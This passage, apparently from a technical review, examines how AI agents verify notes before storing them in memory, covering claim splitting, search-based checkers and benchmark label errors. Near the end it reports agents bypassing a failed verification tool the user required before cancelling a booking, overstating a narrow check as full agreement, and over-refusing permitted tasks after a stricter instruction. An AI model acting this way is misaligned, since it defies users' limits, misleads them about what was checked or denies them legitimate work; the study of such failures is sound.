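Results also conflict for claims about numbers. *QuanTemp* (2024) reported that splitting raised its F1 score by 31.6%. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting lowered accuracy, mainly because some sub-questions were about side issues and misdirected the model's reasoning. Its method already sampled several lines of reasoning that covered different aspects of each claim, so splitting had little to add.

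Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested whether the effect of splitting a claim depends on how evidence is matched to its parts. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts. Annotators labelled each part and marked the relevant sentences in news articles. Qwen3-14B, an open model, then judged whether each original rumour was true or false. Its F1 was 0.564 when it was given the whole claim with all its evidence. The table shows its scores with split claims.

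| Verdicts supplied for the parts | All evidence repeated for each part | Only the evidence for that part |
|---|---|---|
| The annotators' verdicts | 0.587 | 0.627 |
| Qwen's own verdicts | 0.434 | 0.596 |
| None | 0.581 | 0.549 |

Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps when each part has its own evidence and a reliable verdict. The best score is an upper limit, because the annotators' verdicts revealed much of the answer. With matched evidence and no verdicts, Qwen did slightly worse than with the unsplit claim. With its own verdicts, it gained about 0.03, but that score varied by a similar amount between runs and still depended on people choosing the evidence. The clearest result is that splitting does harm when the evidence is poorly matched to the parts. On a second dataset, MMM-Fact, splitting lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688 when the model saw the parts with the full set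 of evidence and no verdicts.

They also argue that a checker that often answers "unverified" does less damage than one that guesses. Their evidence is thin. The more cautious of their two checkers left 35% of parts undecided, against 16% for Qwen, but with matched evidence it led to a slightly lower final score (0.584). It also recognised only 4% of the false parts, while Qwen recognised 31%. This would matter less in a memory gate that refused to store undecided claims.

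Other variables include the length of the text and the strength of the checker, according to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025). *Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out that a bad split can produce the wrong overall verdict even if the checker judges every part correctly.

This is a reason for an admission gate not to split a short note that contains one fact, and to split a longer note when its parts need different evidence. Splitting every note would also be slow. *VeriFastScore* (2025) calculates that VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches for a typical 14-sentence answer, which takes around 100 seconds. At the same rate, a three-sentence note would need about 13 calls and searches and take about 20 seconds.

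### How errors add up across a note

A gate that splits a note into claims must combine several verdicts into one decision. The strictest rule stores the note only if every claim passes. CREDENCE uses a similar rule for its final labels, marking the whole as refuted if any part is refuted and as undecided if any part is undecided. Under such a rule, true claims can't make up for a false one, but each additional claim gives the checker another chance to reject a good note by mistake.

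With GPT-4, FacTool accepted 85.3% of true claims and 19.6% of false ones in its general-knowledge test. Suppose a note passes only if FacTool accepts every claim in it. If FacTool's errors were independent, a true note with *n* claims would pass with probability 0.853ⁿ. For five claims this is 0.45, so FacTool would reject more than half of all correct five-claim notes. A note with one false claim among *n* would pass with probability 0.196 × 0.853ⁿ⁻¹.

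| Claims in the note | Entirely true note passes | Note with one false claim passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 20% |
| 3 | 62% | 14% |
| 5 | 45% | 10% |
| 10 | 20% | 5% |

Longer notes are less likely to pass, whether they are right or wrong. For 90% of true five-claim notes to pass, the checker would have to accept about 98% of true claims. Splitting a note too finely makes wrongful rejection more likely, because the checker could wrongly reject any of the extra claims. Trivial claims do less harm, since a checker will nearly always accept them.

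Chern and colleagues also scored whole answers, counting an answer as faulty if it contained any false claim. Of the 50 answers, 23 were sound and 27 were faulty. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Method, using GPT-4 | Sound answers passed (of 23) | Faulty answers passed (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| FacTool | 14 | 2 |
| Self-check with three examples | 12 | 7 |
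| Self-check without examples | 22 | 22 |

FacTool rejected nearly all the faulty answers, but also nine of the 23 sound ones. The self-check without examples passed almost everything, so it hardly worked as a filter, though its claim-level F1 barely reflected this.

FacTool passed 61% of the sound answers. If errors were independent, it would have passed about 47%, since the answers contained 4.7 claims on average and 0.853 to the power of 4.7 is about 0.47. Errors may cluster, with one difficult topic producing several wrong verdicts in the same answer and leaving other answers unaffected. The sound answers may also have been shorter than average, and with only 23 of them, the gap could be due to chance. The 45% estimate for a five-claim note is therefore rough and probably a little low.

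Checking every part does not guarantee that the whole is right. In the arithmetic test, FacTool with GPT-4 rejected all 38 wrong calculations but accepted 20 of the 53 wrong solutions, including the one about the price of glasses. Prose notes have the same weakness when true parts combine into a claim that the source doesn't support.

### Storing only the claims that pass

A gate can avoid most of the compounding by storing each claim that passes and dropping the rest. At FacTool's error rates, a note with four true claims and one false one would add an average of 3.4 true claims and 0.2 false ones to the store. Across FacTool's 50 answers, this rule would have stored 162 claims, 11 of them false. Storing only the 16 answers in which every claim passed would have kept about 75 claims, assuming those answers were of average length, and at least two would have been false. Storing claims separately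 keeps far more true claims but also lets in more false ones.

Splitting can also separate a statement from its qualification. FActScore would divide the last sentence of the Lisbon note into "She is running the project" and "She is running it until September". If the checker found no evidence for the end date, the store would keep only the first claim, and her appointment would appear open-ended. VeriScore prevents this loss by requiring each claim to include its time and place, but it then rejects the whole claim when only the date is in doubt.

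Some claims are relevant only if another claim is supported. Min and colleagues give the example of a sentence listing television programmes in which the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared. The annotators found no support for her appearance in two of them. Splitting the sentence had also produced separate facts stating that each of these two was a television programme, which the annotators labelled irrelevant. A gate that checked each fact alone would store these facts as if they were worth remembering about her.

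Stored claims can mislead even when each one is true. *SoK* notes that a split may preserve truth but not what a reader would infer. For example, the note "The client approved the plan on Monday and withdrew approval on Tuesday" could be split into two claims. If only the first passes the check, the stored claim is true but would lead an agent to act on a plan the client has rejected. The same can happen if both pass but the agent later retrieves only the first. Statements that limit or reverse each other should therefore stay together as one claim, which the gate accepts or rejects as a whole.

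## Finding outside evidence and reaching a verdict

Once a gate has split a candidate memory into claims, it has to find evidence for each claim and decide what it shows. FacTool runs a fixed pair of searches, so it can't follow up on what it finds. Later fact-checkers read the results of one search before choosing the next, which helps them find the right evidence. They can still reach the wrong verdict when a page is false, out of date or about something slightly different.

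### From SAFE to fact-checking agents

SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) is an early program that searches in this way. It splits an answer into single facts, runs a series of Google searches for each one, and has a model judge whether the search snippets support the fact. *MERMAID* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) compares SAFE's verdicts with human labels on three sets of claims from chatbots' answers. With GPT-4o as its model, SAFE had an F1 of 0.84–0.88 for true claims but only 0.63–0.65 for false ones, partly because true claims far outnumber false ones in at least two of the sets.

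All those searches cost money, so *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a search of Wikipedia. Its counts of supported and unsupported facts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82, respectively. The totals were therefore similar, though the two versions may have disagreed about individual facts. Wikipedia would also be little help with a claim about a local shop or a small company.

Early stopping seems to reduce FIRE's cost more than it improves accuracy, since FIRE's F1 scores were within 0.03 of SAFE's on all three datasets Cao and colleagues used.

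More recent agents also read whole documents. *DeepFact* presents one called DeepFact-Eval, which first reads the report that a claim came from to understand its context. It then runs several searches and summarises each document it finds. Because a summary can leave out the detail needed to judge the claim, the agent also looks in each document for answers to specific questions. If the answers are not enough and there is money left, it starts another round.

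### MERMAID and its store of evidence

MERMAID, the program that Cao and colleagues built, saves the evidence it finds and reuses it for later claims. Its main loop looks like this, with one change at the end:

```
check(claim, store):
    parts = the claim's subject, relation, object and topic
    evidence = look up the subject and object in store
    repeat up to 5 times:
        step = model(claim, parts, evidence)
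        if step is a verdict:
            save the new evidence in store
            return step
        evidence = evidence + results of the search in step
    save the new evidence in store
    return "not enough evidence"
```

In MERMAID, one model identifies the parts of the claim. Another chooses each step, and can search Google, Wikipedia, Google Scholar or two collections of research papers. The prompt allows only "True" or "False", and the program forces the model to pick one if it has not done so after five steps. An admission gate needs a third answer, because a failed search is weak evidence of whether a note is true.

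In one of the paper's examples, the model checked a claim that *Pirates of the Caribbean: On Stranger Tides* cost more than $456 million to make, adjusted for inflation. The store contained nothing relevant. The first search found a net budget of about $379 million on Wikipedia and a cost of about $410.6 million in Forbes. The model then searched for inflation-adjusted figures and found several pages that gave $456 million. It answered "False" because the claim said "more than".

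With GPT-5-mini, the store cut searches and other tool calls across five test sets from 1,840 to 948. The average of the F1 scores for true and false claims also rose on every set, by 0.02 to 0.06. The smaller gains may be noise, because the paper's scores for what seems to be the same setup differ by up to 0.03 between experiments. The reduction in calls ranged from 26% on scientific claims to 76% on a set of chatbot answers, depending on how much the claims had in common. A personal agent's notes would probably overlap a lot, since they tend to concern the same people and projects.

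Cao and colleagues also gave the evidence that GPT-5-mini had collected to Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, and switched off Llama's search tools. Llama's score rose from 0.54 to 0.65. But GPT-5-mini had collected that evidence while checking the same set of claims, so the test does not measure how much stored evidence helps with new claims.

A store of evidence can also preserve errors. MERMAID records when it found each piece, but it ranks the pieces by their wording and meaning, not their age. It could therefore retrieve an outdated page about a company whenever the agent checks a new claim about that company, unless the developer sets an expiry date.

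### How much more searching helps

The *DeepFact* test set has 621 claims from AI-written research reports on subjects such as public health and control theory. The table shows how five setups performed with GPT-4.1. The error rates are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall. The paper describes the cost of the first two checkers as negligible.

| Checker | False-admission rate | Wrongful-rejection rate | Cost per claim |
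|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 20% | 59% | Negligible |
| FIRE | 41% | 42% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 78% | 1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 23% | 12% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 44% | 11% | $0.21 |

SAFE and FIRE read only snippets, but a single sentence rarely supports a specialist claim in full. SAFE therefore rejected more than half of the supported claims. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, made the opposite mistake and accepted almost any claim if it found documents on the same topic. Giving it a larger search budget lowered its accuracy from 69.1% to 68.3%.

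DeepFact-Eval kept both error rates fairly low, though the same researchers built the tool and the test. Checking claims in groups nearly doubled the false-admission rate, which is a serious problem for an admission gate. The researchers describe the loss as minor because accuracy fell only from 83.4% to 76.3%. But checking claims one at a time is expensive, at $58 a day for an agent that proposes 50 claims a day.

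### Refuted or not enough evidence

Evidence refutes a claim if the two cannot both be true. If the evidence leaves the matter open, the right verdict is "not enough evidence". For example, a lease that ends on 31 May refutes the note "The user's lease ends on 30 June". A web search that finds nothing about the lease does not refute the note, which may still be correct. A gate that treats both results as "false" will throw away many correct notes about obscure or private matters.

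Many benchmarks do not score contradicted claims separately from unproven ones. *MiniCheck* puts both into one "unsupported" class because contradictions are rare in its test data. *DeepFact* labels them separately but combines them in its scores. Published error rates therefore often do not show how frequently a checker mistakes missing evidence for a refutation.

A developer using a checker that answers only "supported" or "unsupported" could run it twice, once on the claim and once on its opposite. If the evidence supports neither, it doesn't settle whether the claim is true. This doubles the number of checks, but adds little compute if the model is small.

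### A general model or a small checker

The verdict can come from a general model, such as GPT-4, or from a much smaller one trained only to compare claims with text. This comparison takes more than matching words. In an example from *MiniCheck*, a summary says that some airlines consider weather and labour problems to be beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the interview it summarises, the expert disagrees about labour but says "Weather, I understand." A checker has to combine several remarks to detect that the summary is only partly supported.

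MiniCheck created training examples that require this kind of combination. It broke a claim into facts and, for each fact, had GPT-4 write two sentences that supported the fact only when read together. GPT-4 then wrote one document using all the sentences and other documents that each left out one sentence. The model learned that the full document supported the claim but the incomplete ones usually didn't. It was trained on 14,000 artificial examples, some made by a second method that starts from real documents, and 21,000 examples from an existing entailment dataset.

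The best version of MiniCheck has 770 million parameters. Across ten datasets, its balanced accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so each model's false-admission and wrongful-rejection rates averaged about 25%. Running all 13,000 checks cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4, at 2024 prices. However, MiniCheck gives only a score, so a developer cannot see which part of a claim failed.

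General models have since moved ahead of MiniCheck. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared a newer, 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck with 12 general models on examples from 14 benchmarks. With nine worked examples in the prompt, OpenAI's o1 had an average F1 of 88.7 across the two classes, compared with 81.2 for MiniCheck. Worked examples helped nearly every general model, but earlier comparisons had usually left them out.

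MiniCheck came close to o1 on scientific claims (89.8 against 93.2). It fell much further behind on claims that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles (74.9 against 85.3) and on claims about complex material such as financial tables (59.3 against 75.1). Part of this weakness comes from its training. Seo and colleagues trained another small model, ClearCheck, on 25,200 examples that require several steps of reasoning, and it scored 81.0 on the Wikipedia claims.

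These general models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their successors may be stronger. A small checker is probably good enough for comparing a short note with one short passage. A gate could use the larger model only for notes that draw on several documents.

### When the evidence misleads

The most basic failure is missing the right page. This is more likely when a claim depends on several pages, because the agent has to find them all. With GPT-5-mini, MERMAID's F1 was 0.72 on claims that needed two Wikipedia articles, 0.59 on those that needed three and 0.62 on those that needed four. Searching for longer does not always help. Cao and colleagues found that Llama models often repeated the same searches until the prompt became very long, and then gave the wrong verdict even though they had found the right evidence.

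Sources can also conflict. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice when they should stop and ask. Each test pairs a task the agent should complete with a nearly identical one that it should not, because the researchers have changed a detail. For example, a file's own data might give its version as 2024 while an official register gives 2025. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of eight categories. On average, the 17 models handled both tasks correctly in 28% of these pairs, and the best score was 40%.

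In the three categories where the problem emerged during the task, the agent had already received the warning sign in a tool's result in 74% of failed runs, but carried on. A gate should therefore have the model list any disagreement between sources before it gives a verdict.

A stronger instruction can help some models but not others. Liu and colleagues told agents to refuse or ask if a request was unclear or tool results contradicted it. Across all eight categories, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 40% to 63% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 59% to 51%, because it was already fairly cautious and now refused many tasks it should have completed.

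A page that was correct when written may be wrong when the agent reads it. The tests that Cao and colleagues used include the claim that Canadians work an average of 1,702 hours a year. The true figure changes from year to year and depends on the definition of working hours. Without a date, a checker cannot tell whether a page with a different number refutes the claim or describes another year.

Several pages that agree may all have copied one source. Suppose a statement has a 50% chance of being true, and a page is four times as likely to make the statement if it is true than if it is false. One such page raises the probability that the statement is true to 80%. Three independent pages would raise it to 98%, but three copies of the same page leave it at 80%. A search can make this problem worse. In the film example, both of the model's queries included the figure "$456M", so they favoured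 pages that repeated it. A better query would leave the number out.

Language models will have written some of those pages. In the *DeepFact* test set, 27% of the claims that the researchers had not deliberately altered were unsupported. They had chosen important and risky claims, so the rate across whole reports may be lower. If somebody publishes such a report, a search can return its errors as evidence, and an agent could find its own earlier mistake. People can also plant false evidence, which easily persuades many models.

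A model may ignore the evidence and rely on its own knowledge. Cao and colleagues found that OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, seldom used the search tools. Giving the smaller model evidence collected by GPT-5-mini raised its score from 0.67 to 0.71. To guard against this problem, a gate can require the model to quote the passage behind its verdict, and software can then confirm that the passage exists. The model still needs some background knowledge. In an example from Seo and colleagues, a checker could match a claim to a football report only if it knew that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United.

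### Wrong labels in the benchmarks

All these error rates depend on labels written by people, and some of the labels are wrong. Seo and colleagues removed many benchmark examples that were too vague to check, then had four general models judge the remaining 1,749. When a model disagreed with the label, three more model judges assessed its reasoning, and people examined the 344 cases in which all three found the reasoning sound. The model was wrong in only 68 of these cases, the label was wrong in 117 (6.7% of the 1,749 examples), and the other 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous.

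Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples raised o1's score from 72.7 to 85.4 when it was given no worked examples. MiniCheck's score rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but its rank fell from second to fifth. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their error rates to the original benchmarks because they had filtered and rebalanced the examples.

The new ranking also needs caution because the researchers looked for bad labels only where a general model disagreed with the label. Every correction therefore favoured at least one general model, and they would have missed any wrong label that all four models accepted. They also removed ambiguous examples, on which MiniCheck had matched the original labels far more often than o1 had.

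Audits of other tests found similar problems. *DeepFact* reviewed disputed cases and raised its estimate of DeepFact-Eval's accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and from 82.0% to 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench. Cao and colleagues reviewed 166 disagreements between a checker and the labels on three benchmarks, including FacTool's. They sided with the checker in 89 cases and with the label in 55, and could not decide the other 22. One label marked as false the claim that Justice William O. Douglas was still alive in 1980, although he lived until January of that year.

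Those disagreements included 122 claims that the checker had accepted but that were labeled as false in the benchmark. The reviewers judged 67 of them true. Published false-admission rates may therefore be too high, although the reviewers saw the checker's evidence, which may have influenced them.

Experts also make many mistakes when they label difficult claims. For *DeepFact*, researchers who had published in the relevant field checked claims from reports on their own subjects. They knew that some claims were hidden tests, but not which ones, and they labelled only 60.8% of the 143 test claims correctly. Since 120 of the 143 contained planted errors, someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. After three rounds of reviewing objections from AI agents, the experts reached 90.9%.

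A developer who labels notes to test a gate should recheck every case where the gate and the label disagree, as well as a random sample of the cases where they agree. Rechecking only the disagreements would find only the label errors that make the gate look better once corrected. It is also risky to compare two memory-writing models using a checker alone, because *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that automatic checkers misjudge accuracy by different amounts for different systems.

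### Trusting a check too far

An agent can misuse a correct verdict by treating it as an answer to a broader question. Liu and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to compare a user's heart-rate peaks with location and symptom records. Two location entries were ten minutes and about 7 km apart, which implies a speed of about 42 km/h, far too fast for someone on foot.

The agent had a tool called `verify_wellness_evidence`, which checked only whether the times in the records matched. Gemini 3 Flash ran it, received a positive result and reported that the records were "in full alignment" without checking the distance. None of the other models named in the case raised the problem either, and some explained the gap by saying the user was probably travelling. That could be true, since 42 km/h is an ordinary speed for a car, but nothing in the records confirmed it.

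The same mistake in a memory gate would make a note seem better supported than it is. If a tool confirms that a meeting is in the calendar, the agent might store "Verified: Maya is leading Tuesday's meeting" even though the calendar doesn't list who is leading it. A checking tool should report what it compared, such as "date and time match; leader not checked", and the gate should mark only the date and time as verified.

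Agents also sometimes proceed when a check fails to run. In another of Liu and colleagues' cases, the user told the agent not to cancel a booking unless a verification tool confirmed the traveller's identity, but the researchers had made the tool return an error. Only two of the seven models described, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, refused to cancel. Claude Opus 4.7 did not call the tool and confirmed the identity from the user's account instead. Software outside the model should therefore block storage unless the required check has succeeded.

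### What search cannot settle

Web search cannot verify private facts such as a tenant's lease date. A search for "Maya is running the Lisbon project" may mislead by finding a different Maya, and it sends a private detail to an outside company.

Preferences have no outside evidence. If a user says that she likes morning meetings, a gate can check the note only against her own words and behaviour, and she may later change her mind. Events inside a task, however, often leave a record. A test program's output shows whether the tests passed, and the mail server's log shows whether the agent sent an invoice. A gate can check these notes only if the agent keeps the original messages and tool outputs.

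## Checking a memory against the record it came from

Many of an agent's most useful notes are about things that no outside source covers. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory in agents that work with users, sets rules for what an agent should remember. For most kinds of candidate memory, the user must have stated or explicitly confirmed the fact, the note must attribute it to the right subject, remembering it must be likely to change a later answer or action, and it must be hard to look up again. The rules exclude anything with an authoritative outside source, such as documentation or a live database.

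The remaining notes are mostly about the user and the work in progress. Usually the only evidence for them is the record, meaning the conversation, document or tool output the writer model drew them from. A gate that compares a note with this record tests whether the note is faithful to it, usually by checking whether the record entails the note.

When the record consists of numbers in known fields, software can do much of the comparison. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which compares financial claims with filed data and uses a solver, a program that tests whether a set of formulas can all be true. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. An agent could check a note about an invoice total in a similar way. A conversation has no such fields, so a model has to judge what the conversation supports.

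### ConsistencyGate

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, present a gate that asks a model the same question about a note several times. The prompt contains the source text and the candidate memory, and it forbids outside knowledge. The model replies with a number from 0 (unsupported or contradicted) to 1 (fully and directly supported), with 0.5 for partial or ambiguous support. If *s*₁ to *s*ₖ are the scores from *K* calls, the gate stores the note when

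(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ) / *K* ≥ τ.

Zhang and Li recommend five calls and a threshold τ of 0.7. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 average 0.72, so the gate would store the note. If the last score were 0.6, the average would be 0.68 and the gate would reject it.

The extra calls add little, as expected when a model repeats its own errors. In a test with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, going from one call to ten lowered the contamination rate only from 6.9% to 5.6%, while the time per note rose from 75 to 683 milliseconds. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 had a larger effect, cutting contamination from 5.5% to 1.2% with five calls.

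Those figures come from MemContam, a synthetic dataset built from five short texts, including a recipe and a spacecraft's mission log. It contains 1,000 correct facts and 1,000 altered ones, so a store without a gate would be 50% contaminated. The recommended settings cut this to 1.2% and rejected almost no correct facts, which implies that the gate let through about 12 of the altered ones.

However, many of the alterations were easy to spot. They included changing a number, inserting "not", replacing a name such as MIT with the word "Another", and adding "which is incorrect" to the end of a sentence. Zhang and Li therefore treat the result as an upper bound on the gate's performance.

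They also built two test sets from existing collections of conversations. LoCoMo-Contam has 50 pairs of facts from ten long conversations, and MSC-Contam has 41 pairs from 20 shorter ones. In each pair, one fact is correct and the other has one wrong detail, such as "Caroline moved from Germany 4 years ago" when she moved from Sweden. A model rewrote every fact as a chat message, the agent extracted a note from the message, and the gate decided whether to store it. With Qwen, contamination fell from 50% to 34.1% on LoCoMo-Contam and to 36.7% on MSC-Contam.

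The counts in the next table are calculated from the published contamination and recall. On LoCoMo-Contam, Qwen's recall was 0.58, so the gate stored 29 of the 50 correct facts. Contamination was 34.1%, so it must also have stored 15 corrupted facts, since 15 / (15 + 29) = 34.1%.

| Model | LoCoMo-Contam: corrupted facts stored / correct facts rejected (of 50 each) | MSC-Contam: corrupted facts stored / correct facts rejected (of 41 each) |
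|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15 / 21 | 22 / 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7 / 20 | 14 / 3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11 / 24 | 26 / 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 / 16 | 18 / 3 |

Gemma and Scout used a threshold that rose from 0.4 to 0.8 as the memory filled up, so the models are not strictly comparable.

With Qwen, the false-admission rate was 30% on LoCoMo-Contam and 54% on MSC-Contam, and the wrongful-rejection rates were 42% and 7%, respectively. The samples are small, so even if the facts were independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the false-admission rates would be 19% to 44% and 39% to 68%. The real uncertainty is probably greater because several facts came from each conversation.

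The contamination rates also depend on the decision to make half of the candidates wrong. If 20% were wrong, roughly the share that Liu and Zhao found in unedited notes, the same error rates would give contamination of about 11% and 13%. Both are still below 20%, but on LoCoMo-Contam the gate would also reject two-fifths of the good notes.

### What the conversation tests measured

In these two tests, a corrupted fact often matched the message it came from, because the message contained the wrong detail. The gate searched the agent's memory for related notes and compared the fact with those, not with the message. Zhang and Li had put all the correct facts into memory beforehand, so the tests measured whether the gate detected conflicts with what the agent had already stored.

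In ordinary use, memory often contains nothing to compare a new fact with, and a fact that conflicts with memory may be an update. If Caroline's old note gave the wrong country and she later corrected it, a gate of this kind could reject the correction. Liu and Zhao's labelling rules avoid this problem by treating a later change of circumstances as an update, not a contradiction.

Memory already contained an explicit version of each correct fact, which also makes the 42% rejection rate harder to explain. Zhang and Li attribute it to facts that the LoCoMo conversations only imply or spread over many turns, but the search may have failed to retrieve the explicit versions. In one of their examples, the gate scored the correct fact "Calvin went to a car show with his dad" 0. They explain that memory held a longer sentence about another person's interest in engineering, which did not directly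 confirm the visit.

Some of the false admissions may not have involved a false note. One corrupted message gave the wrong date for a dance class, but the note extracted from it, "Jon and Gina attended a dance class together", had no date. The test still counted the note as corrupted. The results for a random gate suggest another counting problem. Zhang and Li set that gate to accept each fact with 60% probability, but by the same arithmetic it stored 86 of the 100 facts in LoCoMo-Contam. This could have happened if messages often produced several notes and the test counted a message as admitted when any of them passed.

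The tests also barely measure how rejecting good notes affects later answers, because the correct facts were placed in memory beforehand, regardless of what the gate rejected. On unaltered LoCoMo conversations, where this was not done, the gate lowered question-answering F1 only from 0.271 to 0.267 with Qwen, and from 0.239 to 0.202 with Llama 4 Scout.

Zhang and Li recommend the gate mainly for notes drawn from documents and tool outputs. This is reasonable because a short document puts the relevant evidence in one place, but their evidence for the recommendation comes mostly from the easy synthetic test. They also offer a faster version that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from a single call. It reduced Qwen's contamination to zero on the synthetic data but left it at 40.0% on LoCoMo-Contam, compared with 34.1% for the five-call version.

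### Repairing a faulty note

ProMem, the method in *Beyond Static Summarization*, tries to repair a faulty note instead of storing or rejecting the whole thing. For example, a writer model might write "Sarah has a meeting on 25 September at the Oracle office" when Sarah had said 26 September.

ProMem finds the turn of the conversation that best matches the note. A small entailment model then judges whether the turn entails the note, contradicts it or does neither. ProMem keeps the note if the turn entails it. Here the date in the note conflicts with the turn, so a language model splits the note into three facts: Sarah has a meeting, it is on 25 September, and it is at the Oracle office. The entailment model checks each fact against the same turn. A language model then either corrects the fact that failed, using the turn, or discards it. Finally, ProMem combines the remaining facts into one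 note, with the date changed to 26 September.

The check flagged 108 of the 1,284 items that GPT-4o-mini wrote (8.4%) and 348 of the 2,199 that Llama 3.1 8B wrote (15.8%). The paper presents the flagged items as detected errors but gives no independent count of how many were wrong.

In a test on HaluMem, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, removing the check lowered the accuracy of the notes from 94.7% to 93.4%. The share of questions the agent answered with false content rose from 17.4% to 21.4%, while the share it failed to answer fell from 19.1% to 18.3%. The check thus seems to help later answers more than the small change in note accuracy suggests, though it also seems to lose a little information.

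The 94.7% is not comparable with the scores of about 60% that Chen and colleagues reported for commercial systems. *Beyond Static Summarization* lists Mem0's accuracy as 86.3%, while *TRUSTMEM* lists it as 60.9%. Both papers list the same recall and F1 for Mem0, so they appear to use "accuracy" for two different measures. Even without its check, ProMem scored well above Mem0's 86.3%.

ProMem's main weakness is that it compares each note with a single turn. In an audit of unedited notes, Liu and Zhao found that the writer's cited passages supported 201 notes, 39 of which needed two or more passages together. ProMem would probably flag many notes that depend on more than one passage. The model that repairs flagged notes is given the same single turn, so it could discard a fact that another turn supports.

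Splitting a note can also lose the connection between its parts. ProMem has a separate step that generates questions about causes and the order of events, such as "Is the user learning PyTorch because they like Python?" If the stored notes already answer the question, ProMem treats the relation as clear and adds nothing. Otherwise, it searches the full conversation for support. This can restore a missing relation, but the step would probably miss a false "because" in a stored note, since that note would already answer the question.

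### Checking what an update leaves out or overwrites

An entailment check looks only at what a note contains. It cannot notice that the writer model left out something important or damaged an older note while adding a new one. *TRUSTMEM* describes a checker that examines the whole update. It receives the new text, the affected notes before and after the change, and the edits, and it asks three questions:

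| Check | Question | An error it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Did the update keep the important new information? | A note on the band Emperor omits that it split up and later reunited. |
| Preservation | Did valid older notes survive unless there was a reason to change them? | Saving a user's new phone number deletes her address. |
| Faithfulness | Do the new text or the older notes support everything added? | A text gives Voltaire as an 18th-century writer, but the note places him in the 17th. |

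The examples about Emperor and Voltaire come from the paper, and the address example is invented. The checker, a general language model, also gives the update an overall score between 0 and 1.

The researchers used this checker to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write better updates, not as an admission gate. The model produced several versions of each update, and the checker's scores helped determine which versions the model learned to favour. *Verifiable Memory* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses its checkers only during training. Such training can reduce the share of bad candidates that reach a gate, but it does not stop a bad one from being stored.

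Removing the checker from training lowered the model's average score on a set of memory tasks from 66.3 to 58.7. When the model was trained with the checker, GPT-4o-mini judged that 8.08% of its updates had a major omission, 0.14% distorted a fact and 0.01% added an invented one. *TRUSTMEM* emphasises that these rates were 40%, 79% and 50% lower than the best competing result for each kind of error. For invented facts, the difference is between about 0.02% and 0.01%, which matters little in practice. The large gain was in omissions, where the best competing rate works out at about 13.5%.

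These rates probably make the method look safer than it would be in ordinary conversation, because the judge counted only errors likely to harm a later answer and most of the texts were documents or classification examples. On HaluMem, which scores note extraction and later updates separately, the trained model's notes were 67.8% accurate. The model missed 48.6% of the updates it should have made to existing notes, although every competing system missed more.

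Even one of the paper's examples of a good update adds a detail that the source text does not state. According to the source text, RAAF Base Edinburgh, an Australian airbase, is 25 km north of Adelaide. The stored note also places it "near Edinburgh, South Australia", which is a sensible guess from the base's name.

### When true facts make an unsupported note

A note can be unsupported even when the record supports each event it mentions. Liu and Zhao give the example "The user moved to Boston because of the new job." Suppose the user mentioned a new job in March and a move to Boston in April, but never connected them. The record then supports the job and the move, but not the claim that one caused the other. If the user later lost the job, an agent relying on this note might wrongly assume that they had no reason to stay in Boston.

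A study using an auditing method called DerivAudit found similar errors in notes that nobody had altered. In one note, Tim had been learning the violin for about four months. He was learning the violin, but the four months referred to the piano. In another, Sam was occasionally frustrated with his progress in drawing. He was learning to draw, but his frustration was with his new phone.

DerivAudit lists everything that must be true for a note to be supported, including causes, times and who did what. For the Boston note, the list includes the job, the move and the causal link between them. The note counts as supported only if the evidence supports every item.

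Liu and Zhao audited 400 notes, half from LoCoMo conversations and half from HaluMem. They judged each note first against the passages that the writer model had cited, then again with up to 12 more passages that a keyword search selected from earlier in the history. The citations alone were not enough for 42.5% of the LoCoMo notes and 51.0% of the HaluMem notes. The wider history supplied the missing support for 60.0% and 59.8% of these notes, respectively, or about 112 notes.

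A gate that relies on the writer's citations can therefore reject a good note because the writer cited the wrong passages. It can also accept a bad one. The passages cited for the note about Tim appeared to support it, and only the wider history showed that he had been talking about the piano.

### How often the models accepted unsupported notes

Liu and Zhao then tested three open models as gates on the 391 notes that had a definite label (313 supported and 78 unsupported). Each model judged the notes in three ways: with only the cited passages, with the wider history, and with the wider history plus the list of every claim in the note. The table converts the published rates into counts.

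| Model | Cited passages: unsupported stored / supported rejected | Wider history: unsupported stored / supported rejected | Wider history and list: unsupported stored / supported rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 66 / 30 | 63 / 31 | 60 / 29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52 / 51 | 60 / 9 | 46 / 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65 / 17 | 70 / 8 | 69 / 8 |

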